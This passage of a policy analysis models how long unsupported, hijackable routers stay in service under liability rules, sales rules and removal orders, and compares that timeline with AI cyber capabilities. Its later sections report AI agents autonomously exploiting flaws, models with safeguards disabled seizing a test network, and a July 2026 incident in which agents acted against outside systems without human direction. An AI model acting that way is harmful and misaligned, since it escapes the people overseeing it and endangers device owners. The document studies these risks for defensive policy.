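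He then suggests looking for other people and organisations that are more certain to have resources, and arrives at the owners or operators of equipment that an AI takes over in causing a catastrophe. This reasoning doesn't fit most households with a home router, because they have few resources.

The proposal would rarely apply. Criminals who flooded a website with traffic from hijacked cameras would not trigger it, because no AI had taken over the cameras and the damage would not be catastrophic. An owner could therefore run a vulnerable device for its whole life, and even have it hijacked repeatedly, without facing a claim under the proposal.

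Buterin doesn't specify whether an owner would have to be at fault. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains the main options in existing law. Negligence requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. Strict liability applies even to someone who took reasonable care, but mainly to sellers of defective products and people engaged in unusual, highly dangerous activities, and running an old router fits neither category. Under a negligence rule, many households could argue that they had no reason to foresee an AI catastrophe. Holding them liable without fault would probably take a new law.

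#### Why households would hardly respond

Most households wouldn't know they had anything to fix, because a hijacked router usually keeps working. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues more broadly that consumers of widely used products will not, as a whole, become careful enough to prevent misuse, even if being careful takes each person little effort and mistakes hurt them badly. The essay is about how people use products rather than whether they replace them, but its reasoning fits routers well.

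Households also have a limited ability to pay, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit even for an owner who understands the risk. The yearly value of replacing a vulnerable router, from the owner's point of view, is roughly

chance of a catastrophe × chance that it involves this router × what the owner would have to pay

To illustrate the effect of limited assets with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe in which an AI uses hijacked routers, a 1 percent chance that any given unsupported router is among them, and a court that assigns $1 million of the damage to each router.

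An owner who could pay the full amount would face an expected cost of $100 a year, enough to justify a $100 router almost at once. A household that could pay only $50,000 would face an expected cost of $5 a year. Over seven years that comes to $35, which wouldn't by itself justify replacing the router. If the catastrophe happened, the household would be ruined and the victims would recover only 5 percent of its share of the damage.

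Publicity might change some people's behaviour more than this calculation suggests, because news that a family could lose its home over an old router would frighten people into replacing theirs. But the people who respond are probably those who already install updates, while people who have forgotten their router would still not know about the risk.

#### Firms and insurers

Businesses are a better target for liability than households, because a firm can list the equipment on its network and make someone responsible for it, and it usually has more to lose. CISA's directive doesn't cover private firms, so liability could fill that gap. But a shop or dentist's office with one old router and no IT staff would still behave much like a household.

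Insurance could extend the incentive to smaller owners. An insurer that had to pay for damage from hijacked equipment could charge more for unsupported routers or refuse to insure firms that use them. With annual policies, it could introduce these terms for most customers within 12 months, much faster than people normally replace routers. Home insurers could do the same, and their customers would then face a small, certain cost instead of a small chance of financial ruin.

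This would work only if insurers agreed to cover the risk. They normally rely on most customers not making a claim in the same year, but one AI catastrophe could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers might therefore exclude AI catastrophes or cap payouts at a low amount. An exclusion would leave households with no insurer checking their equipment.

#### Liability for those who can act at scale

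The best reply to these objections is that the law doesn't have to place the burden on households. *Principles For Product Liability* proposes, as a rough guide, that whoever can prevent a problem at the lowest cost should be liable for it. For a supported router with an unpatched flaw, that is usually the manufacturer, because one fix can protect every unit. If an internet provider manages the router, it is the provider. It is plausibly the owner only when the router is unsupported and was bought in a shop, and even then the manufacturer could have supported it for longer.

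Buterin's wording already includes many providers. A provider owns the routers it rents out, and it could count as the operator of others it controls remotely. In the example above, a provider with one million unsupported routers would expect about 10,000 of them to be involved in a catastrophe. Its share of the damage would be $10 billion, and its expected cost would be $100 million a year. Replacing all one million routers at $100 each would cost about the same as one year's expected cost. The provider also has staff who can do this calculation and a list of the customers who need a new router.

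The law's effect would depend heavily on how it calculates liability and whom it holds liable. If a provider were liable for all the damage whenever an AI used even one of its routers, replacing half of the weak ones would hardly reduce its risk, because an attacker may need only a hundred devices. Liability in proportion to the number of hijacked devices would reward each replacement. A law that applied only to owners could also lead providers to sell routers instead of renting them, which would shift the burden back to households. Covering operators too would make the law harder to avoid.

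Even a well-designed liability law wouldn't guarantee that anyone replaced old routers. According to the essay on product liability, companies can choose to accept the cost of liability if the benefits of their product are greater. That flexibility is useful when a ban would be too blunt, but it makes the effect on old routers less predictable than a removal order. A large enough catastrophe would also exceed what any provider could pay, the same weakness that household liability has at a smaller scale. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere. He prefers liability on users partly because it is less likely to encourage surveillance, a real concern if providers have to inspect what customers connect to their networks.

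*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* instead proposes holding anyone who deploys an AI model liable for the model's actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, regardless of fault. It argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent the harm bears full responsibility. A company running an AI agent can test, restrict and monitor it, while a router owner has no influence over it.

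Deployer liability is the better first choice when the deployer is a company that courts can reach. It would do little about criminals, hostile states or an AI that had escaped its operator's control, which is where secure equipment matters most. Buterin acknowledges a similar limit, that liability in general doesn't deal with militaries and others above the law. The two approaches can work together, with deployers responsible for their agents and large equipment operators responsible for keeping their devices secure.

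A more practical version of Buterin's idea could charge providers a fixed penalty for each unsupported router they still managed six months after its EoL date, whether or not anyone had hijacked it. Regulators could check compliance from the providers' own records, and providers could predict the cost well enough to include it in next year's budget. If such a law took as long as Britain's product security act, it would take effect about two and a half years after its introduction. Providers that expected it to pass could start replacing routers sooner.

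## Calculating how long the vulnerable population would take to shrink

Once a rule on new routers becomes binding, the time the vulnerable population takes to shrink depends on how quickly people retire their existing devices and on how many of the old and new devices are vulnerable.

### How many old devices remain

Let *R*(*t*) be the share of pre-rule devices, meaning those in use when the rule takes effect, that are still in use *t* years later. In the simplest case, sales are steady and every device lasts exactly *L* years. The ages of the devices in use are then spread evenly between zero and *L*, and an equal batch leaves each year:

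*R*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/*L*, until *t* = *L*

If routers last seven years, a seventh of the old stock leaves each year and nothing remains after seven.

In another simple case, age makes no difference, and owners are as likely to unplug a one-year-old router as a ten-year-old one. The retirement rate is then constant, and if *L* is the mean life,

*R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/*L*)

If devices have a mean life of seven years, the share of the old stock still in use falls to 87 percent after one year, 37 percent after seven and 14 percent after fourteen, approaching but never reaching zero.

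Real devices probably fall somewhere between these cases. To cover any pattern, let *S*(*a*) be the share of devices still in use at age *a*, and let *μ* be the mean life. If shops sell *b* devices a year, the number in use at each age is *b* × *S*(*a*), and adding up all ages gives a total of *b* × *μ*. After *t* years, the surviving pre-rule devices are the ones aged *t* or more. Dividing their number by the total gives

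*R*(*t*) = (1/*μ*) ∫ *S*(*a*) d*a*, with *a* running from *t* to infinity

Both simpler formulas follow from this one. It also shows that the old stock starts to shrink at a rate of 1/*μ* a year, whatever the shape of *S*. In two countries with the same mean life, the old stock would therefore shrink at the same rate at first, even if one had far more very old routers, and the difference would appear only years later.

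### From old devices to vulnerable ones

The vulnerable share of all devices in use is

*V* = *R* × *v*_old + (1 − *R*) × *v*_new

where *v*_old is the share of the remaining pre-rule devices that are vulnerable, and *v*_new is the same share for devices sold under the rule.

While *R* falls, *v*_old rises, because the remaining pre-rule devices lose support one model after another. The example router from earlier sections gets updates for three years after purchase and stays in use for seven. For now, a device counts as vulnerable only if it is unsupported.

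| Years after the rule takes effect | Old devices remaining (*R*) | Unsupported share of those (*v*_old) | Unsupported old devices, as a share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 71% | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| 5 | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| 7 | 0% | – | 0% |

The number of unsupported devices doesn't fall for the first three years. Each time an owner unplugs an unsupported router, another pre-rule router stops getting updates. The rule can't help during that time because the new routers would get updates anyway. With a constant retirement rate, the unsupported share starts at 65 percent instead of 57, but it also stays level for three years.

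The value of *v*_new sets a lower limit on the result. Suppose the rule requires five years of updates from purchase, but people still keep their routers for seven. New routers will then be unsupported for their last two years, so the unsupported share of all routers would fall from 57 percent to 29 percent by the fifth year and stay there. Only longer support or earlier replacement could lower it further.

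Supported devices can also be vulnerable if their owners haven't installed the updates, so the true values of *v*_old and *v*_new are higher than the ones in this example.

### A law passed in 2027

Suppose a legislature passes a law on new routers in 2027, and it applies from the start of 2029. That is quick compared with the EU's law. Suppose also that routers stay in use for seven years on average, the central figure from the evidence on use times.

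If every router lasts exactly seven years, half of the old stock is gone by mid-2032 and 90 percent by spring 2035. With a constant retirement rate, half is gone by late 2033 and 90 percent by early 2045. The two assumptions put the halfway date little more than a year apart, but the 90 percent date almost ten years apart.

An incentive that also doubled the constant retirement rate would bring those last two dates forward to mid-2031 and early 2037. In a country with ten million routers, owners would have to replace about 2.5 million in the first year instead of 1.3 million. None of the measures discussed so far has a record of getting households to replace routers that much faster.

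The table below varies one assumption at a time. It sets *v*_old at 100 percent, the level it reaches once every remaining pre-rule device has lost support, so *V* equals *R* if new devices are perfectly secure.

| Case | *V* falls to 50%, fixed life | *V* falls to 50%, constant rate | *V* falls to 10%, fixed life | *V* falls to 10%, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: seven-year life, binding from 2029, *v*_new of zero | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 | 2045 |
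| Five-year life | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2040 |
| Nine-year life | 2033 | 2035 | 2037 | 2049 |
| Binding from 2032 | 2035 | 2036 | 2038 | 2048 |
| *v*_new of 5% | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 | 2049 |
| *v*_new of 20% | 2033 | 2035 | Never | Never |

A longer lead time delays every date by the same amount, while vulnerable new devices mainly delay the later dates. If 5 percent of new devices are vulnerable, the halfway date hardly moves, but with a constant rate the 10 percent date slips by more than four years. If 20 percent are vulnerable, *V* can never fall below 20 percent.

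#### A removal order instead

A removal order directly affects *R*. Suppose the government orders owners to unplug their pre-rule devices during 2029, and those who ignore the order retire theirs at the usual constant rate.

| Measure | Old devices left at the start of 2030 | Date when 10% are left |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rule only | 87% | Early 2045 |
| Order that half of owners obey | 43% | Spring 2040 |
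| Order that 80% of owners obey | 17% | Late 2033 |

Even if half of owners ignored the order, it would shrink the vulnerable population more in one year than the sales rule would in five. After that, the population would shrink only as fast as under the sales rule, and doubling the retirement rate would reach the 10 percent mark three years sooner than the order. People who ignore an order are probably also slow to replace their equipment, so the later dates are optimistic.

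Because sales of weak devices would refill the stock after a removal order, the order and a sales rule complement each other.

### How few devices an attacker needs

Halving the number of vulnerable devices would still leave enough for the state-linked botnets, which used only a tiny fraction of them: about 30,000 for Raptor Train, 1,500 for JDY and 100 for KV. ThaiCERT's *AryStinger Botnet Malware Found Taking Over More Than 4,000 Older D-Link Routers* describes another small botnet, which has been scanning for targets since mid-March 2026.

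The 2025 count found 1.88 million unsupported, vulnerable devices on the public internet. Reducing that to 30,000, a factor of about 63, takes about six halvings. If devices go offline at a constant proportional rate and last seven years on average, the population halves every 4.85 years (7 × ln 2), so six halvings take 29 years. Reducing it to 1,500 takes just over ten halvings, or about 50 years. If every device instead lasts exactly seven years, the old stock is gone within seven years.

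A third pattern helps explain that gap. Suppose 95 percent of routers last 6.5 years and the other 5 percent last 16.5. The mean is still seven years. Half of the old stock is gone after 3.5 years and 90 percent after 6.3, exactly as with the fixed life. The two patterns differ only in how long the last tenth takes to disappear.

| Vulnerable devices left | Botnet of about that size | Years, if all last seven years | Years, if 5% last much longer | Years, at a constant rate |
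|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Raptor Train, August 2024 | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| 4,000 | AryStinger, 2026 | 7 | 16 | 43 |
| 1,500 | JDY, June 2026 | 7 | 16 | 50 |
| 100 | KV, in a typical month | 7 | 16 | 69 |

One router in twenty is enough to double the wait, even with the same mean life and the same dates for the first 90 percent. When attackers would run short of vulnerable devices therefore depends on the ones people keep longest. An incentive for attentive owners to upgrade a year or two earlier would improve the averages but not change the later dates. Finding and unplugging forgotten routers would bring the end date much closer, with little effect on the average.

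#### Why these figures are only illustrations

The longest times in the table are implausible as predictions. A constant rate implies that a few routers from 2028 would still be running in the 2090s, but by then their power supplies would have failed or their networks would have shut down. The constant-rate results are best treated as upper limits and the fixed-life results as lower limits.

The starting number is also very uncertain. If only one in ten of the search engine's records is correct, there were about 188,000 devices, and the number would fall to 30,000 in 13 years and to 1,500 in 34. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans for security problems, found over 57,500 internet addresses with end-of-life devices or software in one of its reports on exposed web services. Starting from that number, the population would fall to 30,000 in less than five years. Counting devices that scans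 can't see would raise the starting number and lengthen these times. At a constant rate of decline, every tenfold error in the starting number changes the time to reach a given level by 16 years.

The table includes only devices that are already unsupported. More pre-rule devices will lose support later, which in the earlier example would add three years to each constant-rate figure.

It also leaves out new devices. Thirty thousand is only 1.6 percent of 1.88 million. If owners replaced all 1.88 million devices and 2 percent of the replacements were vulnerable, 37,600 would be vulnerable, and the number would never fall to 30,000. For it to fall to 1,500, no more than about one replacement in 1,250 could be vulnerable. No sales rule is likely to achieve that, so in practice *v*_new may matter more than the last of the old routers.

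A shortage of vulnerable devices would probably begin to hurt attackers before the number of devices fell to the size of their botnet, because several groups compete for the same ones. But attackers can also turn to other equipment or rent connections. The table therefore compares the number of vulnerable devices with the size of a botnet, and is not a prediction of when any botnet would disappear.

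### Testing the model on American cars

Few countries have good records of how routers leave service, but the United States has them for cars. Since 1 September 2011, US rules have required all new cars and light trucks to have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help the driver keep control in a skid. Like a router rule, this requirement didn't make owners of older vehicles do anything.

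NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), a research note from the US road safety regulator, estimates that 26 percent of the vehicle fleet had electronic stability control in 2011 and 46.5 percent had it in 2014. The share rose by 6.6 percentage points in 2013 and 6.9 in 2014, when every new vehicle had the system. New vehicles therefore made up nearly 7 percent of the fleet each year, which implies an average vehicle life of about 15 years if the fleet's size is steady.

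That is enough to calculate what each formula would have predicted starting from 2011, when 74 percent of vehicles lacked the system. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) shows what happened. The institute, a US non-profit that studies insurance losses, combined vehicle registrations with data on which models offered each feature.

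| | Vehicles without stability control in 2023 | Date when 5% are without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed life of 15 years | Almost none | Early 2020s |
| Constant rate, mean life of 15 years | 33% | About 2051 |
| Highway Loss Data Institute | 20% | 2034 (forecast) |

The real figure for 2023 is between the two formulas' results, somewhat closer to the constant-rate one. The true share of vehicles without the system is probably above 20 percent, because the institute counted a model as having it even if it was an optional extra that the buyer may not have chosen. NHTSA's figures are also imperfect, because they leave out equipped vehicles from before the 2006 model year and include newer ones that owners have since scrapped. Despite these flaws, the check shows that neither formula is right by itself and that a router estimate should give both results.

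#### The last few percent

The end of the process has been the hardest part to forecast. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, reported an earlier estimate from the institute that stability control would take 34 years from its introduction in the 1995 model year to reach 95 percent of vehicles, or until about 2029. The institute's 2024 forecast, made with another decade of data, is five years later.

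For side airbags, the same earlier estimate was 15 years to reach half of all vehicles and another 16 to reach 95 percent. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) explains that the remaining 5 percent can take decades more because some owners are too attached to their cars to give them up. The institute notes that no feature has yet reached 100 percent, and that none may ever do so because of collectors' cars. Few people collect old routers, but routers that owners have forgotten about also keep replacement from reaching 100 percent.

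#### Makers that act before they have to

The car data also suggest that counting from the day a rule takes effect can overestimate how long replacement takes. US rules have required rear cameras on new vehicles since May 2018, and by 2023 an estimated 57 percent of vehicles had one. If new vehicles make up nearly 7 percent of the fleet each year, those built after the rule took effect would account for only about 38 percent of the fleet, so roughly a third of the vehicles with cameras would have been built earlier. Cameras were already standard or optional on 63 percent of new 2011 models.

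Router makers might also offer longer support before a law requires it, especially if the law's date is known years ahead. Starting early brings the first half of the change forward but has less effect on when it finishes. The institute expects rear cameras to reach 95 percent in 2040, 22 years after they became compulsory.

Without a rule, new products don't always improve. Headlights that turn with the steering were standard on a smaller share of new vehicle models in 2020 than in 2015. The institute suggests that simpler headlights had become good enough. Buyers can see how well a headlight works, but they would find it much harder to judge a router's update policy.

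### Windows 10 after its end date

Microsoft's end of standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025 offers a faster example. Hale (2026) reports in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* that 16.9 percent of Windows PCs were still running it the following July, and that the move to newer versions was slowing. By then, the average Windows 10 PC had about three times as many known, unfixed flaws as the average Windows 11 PC. *v*_old therefore rose within nine months, although some of these PCs could still get paid or extended updates.

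StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, gives a higher figure for old systems. IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026) reports its results for July 2026, when Windows 11 had 68.93 percent and all other versions had the remaining 31 percent. Windows 7, released in 2009, was still in third place. The Windows 11 share had fallen by almost a percentage point in a month, but much of that is probably measurement error, since few people go back to an older version. Windows 10 has kept declining, and WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reports that it reached a record low in September, with an especially clear shift in Germany.

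Old versions of Windows should be easier to replace than old routers. Many PCs can move to the new version without new hardware, Microsoft can show a warning on the screen, and companies have staff to plan the change. If a sixth or more of users are still on the old version after nine months under those conditions, a rule that relies on people buying new equipment will take far longer to replace old routers.

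### Where the model fails for routers

Some direct evidence contradicts the assumption of a fixed seven-year life for routers. Censys' *Internet Archaeology* follows Ubiquiti network devices that intruders had renamed with messages such as one about a duplicate password. A researcher found thousands of them online in 2017, and recent Censys scans still found at least one device with nearly every version of the message Censys had traced. Unless someone renamed these devices later, they have been online for years with a visible sign of a break-in that nobody has dealt with. The five unsupported camera models that users of *Am I Infected?* still had at home dated from 2007 to 2012.

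#### Resale

In the European survey, people had passed on about a quarter of the devices they no longer used to someone else. If the seven-year figure covered only the first owner, and a quarter of apparent retirements were transfers, the true retirement rate would be a quarter lower and the mean life 9.3 years. Half of the old stock would then be gone by mid-2035 instead of late 2033, and 90 percent by 2050 instead of 2045. The correction may be smaller, since the survey's participants predicted how long a router would last regardless of who owned it.

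#### Poorer markets

A national calculation treats a router as gone when it leaves the country, but a botnet can use it wherever it is plugged in again. A rich country that replaced its routers quickly could therefore export some of its vulnerable ones. Poorer countries retire routers more slowly, so they would hold a growing share of those that remained. The vulnerable population would fall rapidly at first and then slowly, as in the example in which 5 percent of devices last much longer, and the remaining routers would be concentrated in particular places. Attackers who need a router near an American target would notice the shortage sooner than attackers who only want to flood a website.

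The formulas assume steady sales, which causes a different error in growing markets. As the total number of routers rises, new routers lower the vulnerable share even if nobody unplugs an old one. Attackers benefit from the number of vulnerable devices, so a falling share can give a false impression of safety.

#### Devices left plugged in

Buying a new router doesn't always retire the old one. An owner may keep the old router running to extend the Wi-Fi into another room, and a shop may leave an old camera connected after installing a new system. Sales figures and surveys of recent purchases count these as replacements. If everyone followed Arizona State University's advice to replace network devices every four to five years, and unplugged the old ones, the pre-rule stock would be gone by the end of 2033. If 5 percent of owners bought a new device but left the old one running, some of that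 stock would stay online until those old devices failed or were disconnected.

Vulnerable devices may also stay in use longer than the average device of the same age. In many countries after 2010, the number of computers infected with the Conficker worm fell more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it attacked. People with infected computers were apparently slower than others to upgrade. If the same is true of routers, a retirement rate measured across all households will be too high for the devices that botnets use.

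## How the replacement time compares with AI timelines

Since 2025, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have been able to find and exploit software flaws without help. A law proposed now is too late to replace routers before that ability arrived. The comparison therefore depends on when AI agents fully gain abilities they have only partly shown, such as running a long operation through machines they have taken over. It also depends on when AI research is automated, because AI that helps build better AI could make those abilities arrive sooner.

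### Finding and exploiting flaws

The most thorough record of this ability is in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which rates AI systems by how much work they leave to people. It credits a system with a level only if most of the system's results proved correct.

| Date | What AI agents had done |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found flaws in given targets without help, with 72% of one agent's 886 closed reports judged genuine |
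| August 2025 | Found zero-days in Android apps, 97% of them confirmed |
| May 2026 | Found flaws in code that experts had examined for years, with 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings confirmed |
| July 2026 | Chose outside targets themselves and broke in through previously unknown flaws |
| October 2026 | Matched expert accuracy on real software with a model that anyone can download |

The last row matters most for criminals, because no company can cut off their access to a model they have downloaded. On security benchmarks, downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about eight months. If routers last seven years on average, owners retire only about 9 percent of them in eight months.

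The evidence on router firmware is thinner. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built agents that attacked smart devices, but only in practice environments with deliberate weaknesses. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a test on real firmware, in which agents could not pinpoint flaws correctly until people told them how to check their findings. When the researchers asked for vulnerabilities without that guidance, many of the answers were guesses.

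Other results are stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes a test of 50 AI models by the security company Forescout. Forescout's staff used AI to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, including one in code they had already analysed by hand. Forescout says routers and Wi-Fi access points use OpenNDS to show guests a login page. Red Hot Cyber reports a company's claim that its agent found a critical flaw in the firmware of a Chinese network device without human help. Agents can evidently find flaws in this kind of software, but how reliably they can do so across hundreds of old device models is unknown.

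### Running an operation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack a whole network. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title gained control of the network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

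*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions made the test easier than attacking a well-defended company, but an old home router has no security staff either.

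Zero Energy ended once the model had obtained an administrator's credentials, so the agents didn't have to stay hidden for months or keep control of thousands of machines. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI came closer to a sustained operation, because the agents worked against outside systems for days to weeks without human direction. Lbath and colleagues note that models from other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have since been involved in similar events.

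A botnet of home devices may require less skill than either case. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours in 2016 with a fairly simple program. People still had to keep such networks useful, for example by finding new kinds of device when old ones became scarce or moving to new servers after a takedown. An agent that could do this work around the clock would be a serious change, but none of these tests measured that ability directly.

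### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI. It affects routers only indirectly, by shortening the time before agents gain the abilities they still lack.

The study by Lbath and colleagues is itself an example of how much research labour agents can do. Agents searched 53,057 sources, scored the evidence and argued for higher or lower ratings. Two of the researchers then scored the 16 most recent entries and agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. After the researchers spelled out their standards and the agents rescored everything, the researchers and agents agreed on 90 percent of the steps that the researchers kept. People still set the standards and made the final decisions. The study was research about AI rather than the development of a new model, so it is weak evidence of how close full automation is.

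### Attacks in late 2026

Criminals and states already use AI agents in attacks. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine software made for authorised security testing with cheap downloadable AI models or resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the software works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. It is also easy to detect for now because it generates so much activity.

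None of these attacks exploited a new weakness, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That is reassuring for a company with security staff, but not for the owner of an unsupported router.

The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI in general.) Since at least October, attackers have used AI against organisations worldwide in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. One of their tools, Artex, automates several phases of a break-in, from looking for targets to stealing data. CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

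The FBI found that the attackers tried passwords through proxies. Hijacked routers are often used as proxies, but the FBI didn't identify these ones as home devices, so its warning doesn't show that AI-assisted attackers already rely on old routers.

### What cheap searching does to abandoned firmware

Some old routers have no known vulnerability only because nobody has looked for one. In May 2021, 308 of D-Link's 433 unsupported models had no known vulnerability. These models may have been secure, or too rare for a researcher to spend weeks examining.

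AI makes that search much cheaper. If examining one device model's firmware cost as much as a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy, examining all 308 models would cost about $52,000. The real cost could be much higher, since examining firmware is a different task and some searches would fail. But ten attempts per device model would cost about half a million dollars, which a state or a large criminal group could afford.

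The number of vulnerable D-Link devices would not rise much, because most D-Link devices online are already models with known flaws. The increase could be larger for TP-Link, whose unsupported devices are missing from the 2025 total largely because Tay and colleagues had so few attacks aimed at TP-Link devices.

People can find flaws in abandoned devices too. *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes how staff at the security company Trail of Bits took over an old Netgear router and a Bitdefender home security device from the local network at a contest for discontinued hardware. But researchers have limited time. If they find flaws in old models more slowly because they lose interest rather than because the flaws run out, AI could speed up discovery again.

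#### Old flaws in shared code

A search for flaws in other software can also expose old routers, because their firmware contains outdated copies of widely used libraries. Among flaws whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025. A router that stopped receiving updates in 2018 may contain any of those flaws that affect its libraries.

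AI may not explain the whole increase. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities rose to 2.3 times the 2025 level, but only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of the 2026 records credit an AI system. That share may understate AI's role, because many finders may not mention the AI they used.

Fixing a supported router can make related unsupported models easier to attack, because the update shows where the flaw was. Tay and colleagues compared the web server programs of the two ASUS routers from the 2025 count and found that 60 percent of the functions shared more than 95 percent of their code. Of the 41 attacks that worked on an unsupported model, 13 also worked on a supported one. JDY's operators already scan for affected equipment soon after a disclosure, and some AI companies warn that attacks could follow fixes within hours. But Lbath and colleagues have so far found no clear change in the time between disclosure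 and attack.

### Why AI-written fixes mostly help supported devices

AI can also repair software. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues report that 0.53 percent of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair system for selected partners, later had to be withdrawn. A low withdrawal rate doesn't prove that every fix removed the flaw. Most of the evidence on how well AI checks its own fixes also comes from the companies that built the systems.

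Writing a fix is only one step, and the other steps have not become noticeably faster. In one large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

#### Proofs that code can't crash

Machine-checked proofs could prevent some flaws. A proof covers every possible input within stated limits, not just the inputs someone tested, and a separate program checks each step. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs.

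EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 specified starting points in the code, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of processor. Because the proofs concern compiled code, which differs between processors, a router maker using a different type would need new proofs. A proof that a program can't crash also doesn't rule out a factory password or a debugging feature left on, so it wouldn't have slowed Mirai or Kimwolf, which spread through such weaknesses.

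#### The missing last step

A supported router gets a better library only through a new firmware version, and nobody builds new firmware for an abandoned router. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, expects AI to cause a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly found flaws, The Record reports. Abandoned devices will get almost none of those updates, even though the flaws that affect them will also become public. *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, in Security Affairs, reports that the agency advises replacing such technology or bringing it back into support.

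AI could make the second option cheaper. If an agent can write and test most fixes, a maker needs fewer engineers to support a ten-year-old model. A legal duty to provide longer support would then cost makers less than it would have a few years ago. It would still do little for models that lack the memory for updates, or for those whose makers have closed or lost the code.

### What the forecasts predict

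Official forecasts of AI-enabled attacks have short horizons, and they predict different events.

| Source | Date | Predicted event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, earlier assessment | Before 2026 | AI increases attacks on systems without security fixes | By 2027 |
| Five Eyes intelligence alliance | June 2026 | AI fundamentally changes cyberattack and defence | Within "months" |
| NCSC | November 2026 | AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK | Within two years |

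The NCSC called the 2027 prediction almost certain, and the rise it reported in November 2026 fits that prediction well. The Five Eyes forecast comes from *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), and the two-year forecast comes from the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) covers only the period to 2028. Buterin's five-year horizon in *d/acc* is longer, but it is a premise for choosing policies.

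None of these is a forecast of when AI will reach human level, which is a separate question. An AI doesn't have to match people at everything to run a network of hijacked routers, and one that did might have better options.

People disagree more about how long the danger will last. Lbath and colleagues report that some practitioners expect the surge of newly found flaws to end once AI has searched existing code, while others think fixing flaws one at a time will never catch up. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more at first, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Chismon and Anthropic could both be right about supported software. The optimistic view is much less plausible for an abandoned router, because finding all its flaws doesn't get any of them fixed.

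### The expected reduction at arrival

A forecast and a replacement curve can be combined into one number. For each year, multiply the chance that the event arrives then by the share of old devices already gone, and add up the results:

expected reduction at arrival = Σ *p*(year) × share removed by that year

The event being forecast is an AI running a long operation through hijacked home devices without human direction. The comparison uses the earlier example of a law that applies to new routers from the start of 2029, and assumes routers are used for seven years on average. None of the official sources gives yearly probabilities, so the ones below are invented. The short forecast roughly follows the NCSC's two-year horizon. The long one reflects the view that sustaining such an operation is much harder than breaking into a test network.

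| Arrival at the start of | Old routers gone, constant rate | Old routers gone, fixed life | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 2029 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| 2030 | 13% | 14% | 15% | 5% |
| 2032 | 35% | 43% | 10% | 10% |
| 2035 | 58% | 86% | 5% | 25% |
| 2040 | 79% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 2045 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

With the short forecast and a constant retirement rate, only three rows contribute to the sum, which is 0.15 × 13 + 0.10 × 35 + 0.05 × 58, or about 8 percent. The same sum for the long forecast is 65 percent. In the next table, the removal orders take place during 2029, and owners who ignore them replace their routers at the constant rate.

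| Measure | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rule, constant rate | 8% | 65% |
| Sales rule, fixed life | 11% | 81% |
| Sales rule and an order that half of owners obey | 19% | 80% |
| Sales rule and an order that 80% of owners obey | 26% | 89% |

The choice of forecast matters far more than the choice of replacement curve. The 8 percent is also an average of very different outcomes. Under the short forecast, there is a 70 percent chance that the event arrives before the law has removed any routers.

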